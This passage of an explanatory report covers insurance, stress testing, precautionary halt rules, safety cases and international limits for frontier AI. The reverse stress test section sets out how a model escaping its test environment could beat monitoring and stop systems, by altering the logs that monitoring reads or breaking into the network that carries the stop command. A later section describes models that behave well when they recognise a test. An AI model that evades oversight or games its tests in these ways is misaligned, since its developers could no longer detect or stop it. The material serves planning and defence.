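| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since attackers choose when to act |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Increasingly | Poorly | Hardly |
| Losses are independent of one another | Mostly | No | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | Only if the policy sets one | Only if the policy sets one |
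| Both sides can accept the premium | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| The insured has little chance to cause the loss or take less care | Mostly | Partly | Doubtful |

Insurers already sell cover for losses like the one in the first column. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against AI models becoming less accurate as the world changes. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by Lloyd's that covers liabilities from AI, including when it makes things up. Coalition covers the cost of responding to deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

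Many other losses fall under older policies that don't mention AI. If a criminal uses a fake video of the chief executive to trick an employee into sending money, the company might claim under its crime insurance, and the insurer might dispute the claim. Some insurers now avoid such disputes by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has issued exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has its own exclusion.

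Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They relied mostly on what insurers publicly say they cover, so their results don't show which claims insurers would pay. Similar uncertainty about cyberattacks became a pressing problem after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and Lloyd's then required property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

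### When every customer uses the same model

Insurers depend on most of their customers not claiming at once. An insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss is only about $19 million, because the number of claims stays close to ten.

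Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes them all to lose $1 million each. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion, so the insurer needs more than 50 times as much capital. The premium must also cover the cost of holding that capital, which could make the insurance too expensive for customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that began with an AI provider's mistake.

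Insurers can limit what they pay for any single event, or limit how many customers they accept who rely on the same AI model. Both measures protect the insurer but leave some of the loss with customers. The second requires insurers to know which model each customer's software runs on, and several insurers in the Bank of England's 2026 exercise lacked that kind of detail.

### Losses larger than the company

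The worst AI losses could also exceed what the developer is worth. Consider a company worth $500 billion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm:

- Expected loss to society: 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to the company: at most 0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

Courts can't collect more than the company has. A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk completely would benefit society by five times its cost, but the company would lose $1.5 billion by paying for it. A company that cared only about its shareholders would refuse any precaution that cost more than $0.5 billion. It might also refuse cheaper ones if it expected a government rescue or thought it would be hard to prove in court that its model was responsible.

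Making the company buy insurance would close only a small part of this gap. If the law required $100 billion of cover on top of the company's own assets, a fair premium for this risk would be about $100 million a year. The company and its insurer together would then face an expected loss of $0.6 billion, only 6% of society's. The premium alone would barely change the company's behavior, so any large benefit would have to come from the conditions the insurer attaches to the cover.

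### Insurers as regulators

Insurers can inspect companies, require safety practices, charge more for risky behavior and refuse to cover those that won't comply. They have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care because someone else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

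Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic risks to people who aren't an AI company's customers. Customers punish a company whose product harms them, but they have less reason to leave one whose product might harm strangers. Founders also tend to be overconfident, and competition for market share discourages them from spending on safety. An insurer has more reason to look for catastrophic risks because it would have to pay for the damage.

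Critics also have plenty of evidence. Insurers have underpriced policies to win customers and have failed to coordinate. Some have encouraged companies to comply superficially or to hide information that could be used against them in court. Ten insurers competing for OpenAI's business might well try to win it by asking fewer questions.

Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance and proposes one that covers only catastrophes. Ideally, a few large developers would jointly own a specialized insurer. Because each would help pay for the others' disasters, each would have a reason to insist on inspections. This would also make developers less tempted to judge their risk only by comparison with rivals. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, since no outsider would then have a reason to check its work.

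A joint insurer would still have the problems of pricing and size. With $100 billion to pay out, it could cover 1% of a $10 trillion loss. Its inspectors would also need access to secrets that competing developers don't want to share. If the law required insurance before a model's release, the insurer could effectively ban a model by refusing to cover it, so legislators would have to decide how much of that power to give to an insurer that the developers own.

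## Stress tests and precautionary rules applied to frontier AI

An insurer deciding whether to cover a new AI model has few past disasters to study. If someone describes a specific disaster in enough detail, the insurer can still estimate what it would cost, as American insurers already do for terrorism.

### Writing disasters and pricing them

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, and it asks them what such attacks might cost. In one exercise, insurers had to imagine a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb in downtown Atlanta spreads radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers to the northeast at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. They estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

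Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent version of this exercise for AI. They argue that missing probabilities are only part of the difficulty, because nobody has yet imagined many of the disasters AI could cause. Each round has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
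2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

To combine the estimates, the agency multiplies the expected number of events per year by the average loss for each kind of disaster, then adds up the results. Suppose that known kinds of AI accident happen twice a year and cost $50 million each. Underwriters give one imagined disaster a 1% yearly chance of costing $10 billion, and another a 0.1% chance of costing $200 billion:

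(2 × $50 million) + (1% × $10 billion) + (0.1% × $200 billion) = $400 million a year

An analyst who considered only past events would get $100 million.

In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning. A good story includes at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In this one, the AI developer could have noticed the request and told security agencies, which could have checked laboratories or warned the subway. Planners can use these points even if they don't trust the estimate of how likely the attack is.

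Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be skeptical of a frightening story. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are equally alarmed, their estimates could lead a regulator to block a model that is safe enough.

The paper's results are mathematical and don't estimate the actual risk from AI. In its model, analysts who ignore imagined disasters underestimate both the expected loss and how widely losses could vary. Writing stories helps most in the early rounds, and the agency should stop when another story would cost more than it is worth. But the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about imagined losses average to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate these losses, adding imagined disasters could make the total less accurate, and no one could tell, because the disasters haven't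 happened.

The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of this proposal, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost, as they do for Lloyd's disaster scenarios, but not how likely it is. Specific details make the cost easier to estimate but the likelihood harder. The chance of a bomb on the specified corner at the specified minute is practically zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any similar attack, without counting the same attack under two scenarios.

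### Exercises for an AI emergency

Planners need to know whether anyone could contain a disaster, as well as how much harm it would do. In 2025 the research organization RAND published lessons from a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, whose players acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks. At first they didn't know whether a hostile state or AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on the answer, because officials can threaten a government but not a program that is spreading by itself. The exercise pointed to a need for experts who can quickly analyze AI and cyber incidents, infrastructure that can withstand attack, and response plans and lines of communication agreed in advance.

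Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. He considered three last resorts: setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue system. None was dependable. The first two would do enormous damage, and no authority can switch off the whole internet. The third could create another system that people can't control.

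Responders have better options early on. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer can restrict access to the model, and companies that rent out computing power can suspend the hardware it needs to spread. But a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and a computing company needs to know which customer's machines to suspend. The paper also recommends regular tabletop exercises so that staff remember what to do.

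Governments also need to know how AI systems might fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which suggests that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. The paper proposes that AI companies share the accident scenarios they develop, so that officials can use them in response plans and exercises. A company might hesitate to give officials a list of its weaknesses, especially if a court could later use it as evidence.

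### Working back from a model that nobody can stop

A developer can run a reverse stress test that starts from the failure "we could not stop a harmful model in time." Suppose a model that escaped its test environment would need 60 minutes to copy itself to computers the developer doesn't control. The failure occurs if the developer takes longer than that to detect the escape and stop the model.

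| Step | Current plan | Faster stop command | Automatic pause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the escape | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Somebody answers the alert | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Managers decide what to do | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 20 minutes at most |
| Staff stop the model | 15 minutes | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| **Total** | **100 minutes** | **About 86 minutes** | **About 46 minutes** |

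The 35 seconds is OpenAI's figure for its new central stop system. In this example, the faster command alone would still come too late, because the managers cause most of the delay. The company succeeds only if the work also pauses automatically when the managers haven't decided within 20 minutes.

The managers then look for ways the improved plan could fail. The last three steps take about 31 minutes, so the plan fails if monitoring takes more than about 29 minutes to detect the escape. OpenAI's target in August 2026 was to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which would be slightly too slow here. The plan could also fail if:

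- the company had left monitoring off during the test, as OpenAI did in July
- the model had altered the records that the monitoring system reads
- the stop command depended on a network that the model had broken into
- someone had already stolen a copy of the model.

Some of these failures are likely to happen together. A model skilled enough to escape may also be able to alter records and block a stop command, so the company should keep records that nobody can change and run the stop system on a separate network.

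A precautionary rule could take the most urgent decision, whether to stop work, away from managers. According to 日本時事新聞, by November 2026 OpenAI was training its most advanced models without an internet connection, and work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. False alarms would stop useful work, but a short interruption would do little harm compared with a model escaping.

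### Tests that models recognize, and tests that go out of date

An AI model, unlike a building, might behave differently because it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of tests.

Developers can avoid part of this problem in an emergency drill by having a person or a simple program play the escaped model. The drill then measures how quickly the staff and the stop system respond, without depending on how the real model behaves. It can't measure how likely the real model is to try to escape.

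Test results also go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in January 2024, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to an AI model made little difference to their plans. Eighteen months later, in July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk. The RAND result may have been correct for the models of its time, but it did not justify leaving later models without safeguards.

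### Halting as a precaution

OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it did not have definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier, when it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model needed stronger protection against misuse for weapons.

The strongest precaution in these companies' policies is to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers set conditions for doing so if their safeguards are insufficient to manage the risks. OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models is one example.

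This is a conditional precautionary rule. It requires evidence of what the model can do, but no estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Because work continues below the threshold, the rule avoids the paralysis that Sunstein criticized in stronger versions of precaution. A halt is also easier to reverse than most catastrophes, since the company can resume training later but can't recall a model that has escaped or a virus that a terrorist has released.

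The rule still reflects a judgment about costs. If a halt costs $2 billion and would prevent a $200 billion disaster, it is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster without the halt is above 1%. A company that promises to halt at the threshold is in effect assuming that models past it carry at least that much risk, even if the company never calculates the figure.

How cautious a precautionary rule is depends on how much evidence it takes to trigger it. A company that acts when it can't rule out a dangerous ability will stop earlier than one that waits for proof, but it will also stop unnecessarily more often. The rule's wording matters too, as OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 showed.

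### Who has to prove what

Under a halt rule, work continues until somebody finds that the model is dangerous. A safety case reverses this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, and the developer must produce it before going ahead. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear:

| What the evidence shows | Halt rule that requires proof of danger | Safety case |
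|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | Stop | Stop |
| Unclear | Continue | Stop until there is a convincing case |
| The risk is acceptable | Continue | Continue |

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. In an early company version, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

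In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, summarizes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The guidelines require documents that explain how training discourages misaligned behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. Developers must also track whether models recognize tests and change their behavior. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply.

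Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

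Six months earlier, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* had criticized AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. It objected that researchers had mostly argued that a finished model was safe to release because tests had found nothing wrong. An aircraft's safety case covers engine tests as well as the careful decisions engineers make throughout design and production. Doing the same for an AI model would mean considering safety before choosing its architecture and training data, and updating the safety case until the company retires the model.

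OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this objection because they apply during training. But reinforcement learning usually begins after the company has designed the model and trained it on huge amounts of text. By then, the company has made many of the decisions that a full safety case would cover, and has spent a lot of money that it would lose by stopping.

The critique also warns of "paper safety," in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because safety cases can worsen people's reasoning. The paper replies that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Both positions have merit, but a team that wants to keep training has an obvious reason to look for evidence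 in favor of continuing, whether or not it calls the result a safety case.

The dissenting report and the vetoes are sensible protections, but OpenAI's employees write the report and its executives hold the vetoes, whereas British nuclear operators have to satisfy an outside regulator. Employees must also feel free to object. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had co-led its safety-case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintained that they had followed the working norms of the time, and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treated the firings as evidence against self-regulation. Whatever the reasons for the firings, someone who fears for their job is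 unlikely to write a frank dissenting report.

### When a rival takes more risk

Caution puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors are less cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safety practices over Astra, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

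OpenAI had anticipated this kind of pressure in its 2025 framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
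- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The clause relies on the usual argument for considering marginal risk, but critics saw it as part of a wider retreat. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, responded to the new framework by saying the "race to the bottom" was speeding up.

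The third condition is weak by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 51% and still be more protective. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 490 would then succeed instead of 10. If half of the additional 480 came from people who could not have used the rival's model, perhaps because it isn't sold in their country, OpenAI would be fulfilling 240 dangerous requests that would otherwise have failed.

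The first condition should rule this out, but it relies on OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk, which its thresholds were meant to make unnecessary. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether an OpenAI model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment, so a rival's release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly.

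### Proposals for shared limits

If all developers had to meet the same limit, pausing would cost each of them less. Suppose a month's pause costs a company $2 billion if it pauses alone, because customers leave for its rivals, but only $500 million if everyone pauses. If the pause would save the company from a $50 billion loss, the probability of that loss at which pausing breaks even falls from 4% to 1%.

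In September 2026, OpenAI committed to seeking mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

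OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can use it to compare models if they all use the same text and measure it in the same way.

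Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a poor measure of danger by itself. Two models could predict text equally well even if one had much more training in hacking and better tools. A company might also lower its model's score by training on text similar to the test. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to use other tests too. It adds that a score can show when a model needs closer examination, but reviewers would still need a way to judge whether people can monitor the model.

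Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of the proposal so far, since a limit that can loosen and has no starting value doesn't yet restrict anyone. But OpenAI also put the burden of proof on the developer at every threshold, which could restrict developers if somebody outside the company judged the evidence.

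On the same day, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

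| | OpenAI | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Who would agree | AI developers | Governments |
| Main idea | Evolving limits on AI relative to people, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Humans always keep control |
| Who would check | Not specified | Independent checks, to be negotiated |

The two proposals could complement each other. OpenAI's has a structure for deciding when to stop but nobody to enforce it. Governments could enforce a stop by law, but they would need a definition of "control" precise enough to test. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, so a G20 agreement could cover most of the competition. It will be hard to reach because each of the two countries may fear that the other will continue in secret.

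This approach could also delay Britain's own AI rules. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). A national law would cover fewer developers than an international agreement, but Parliament could pass one without waiting for the United States or China.
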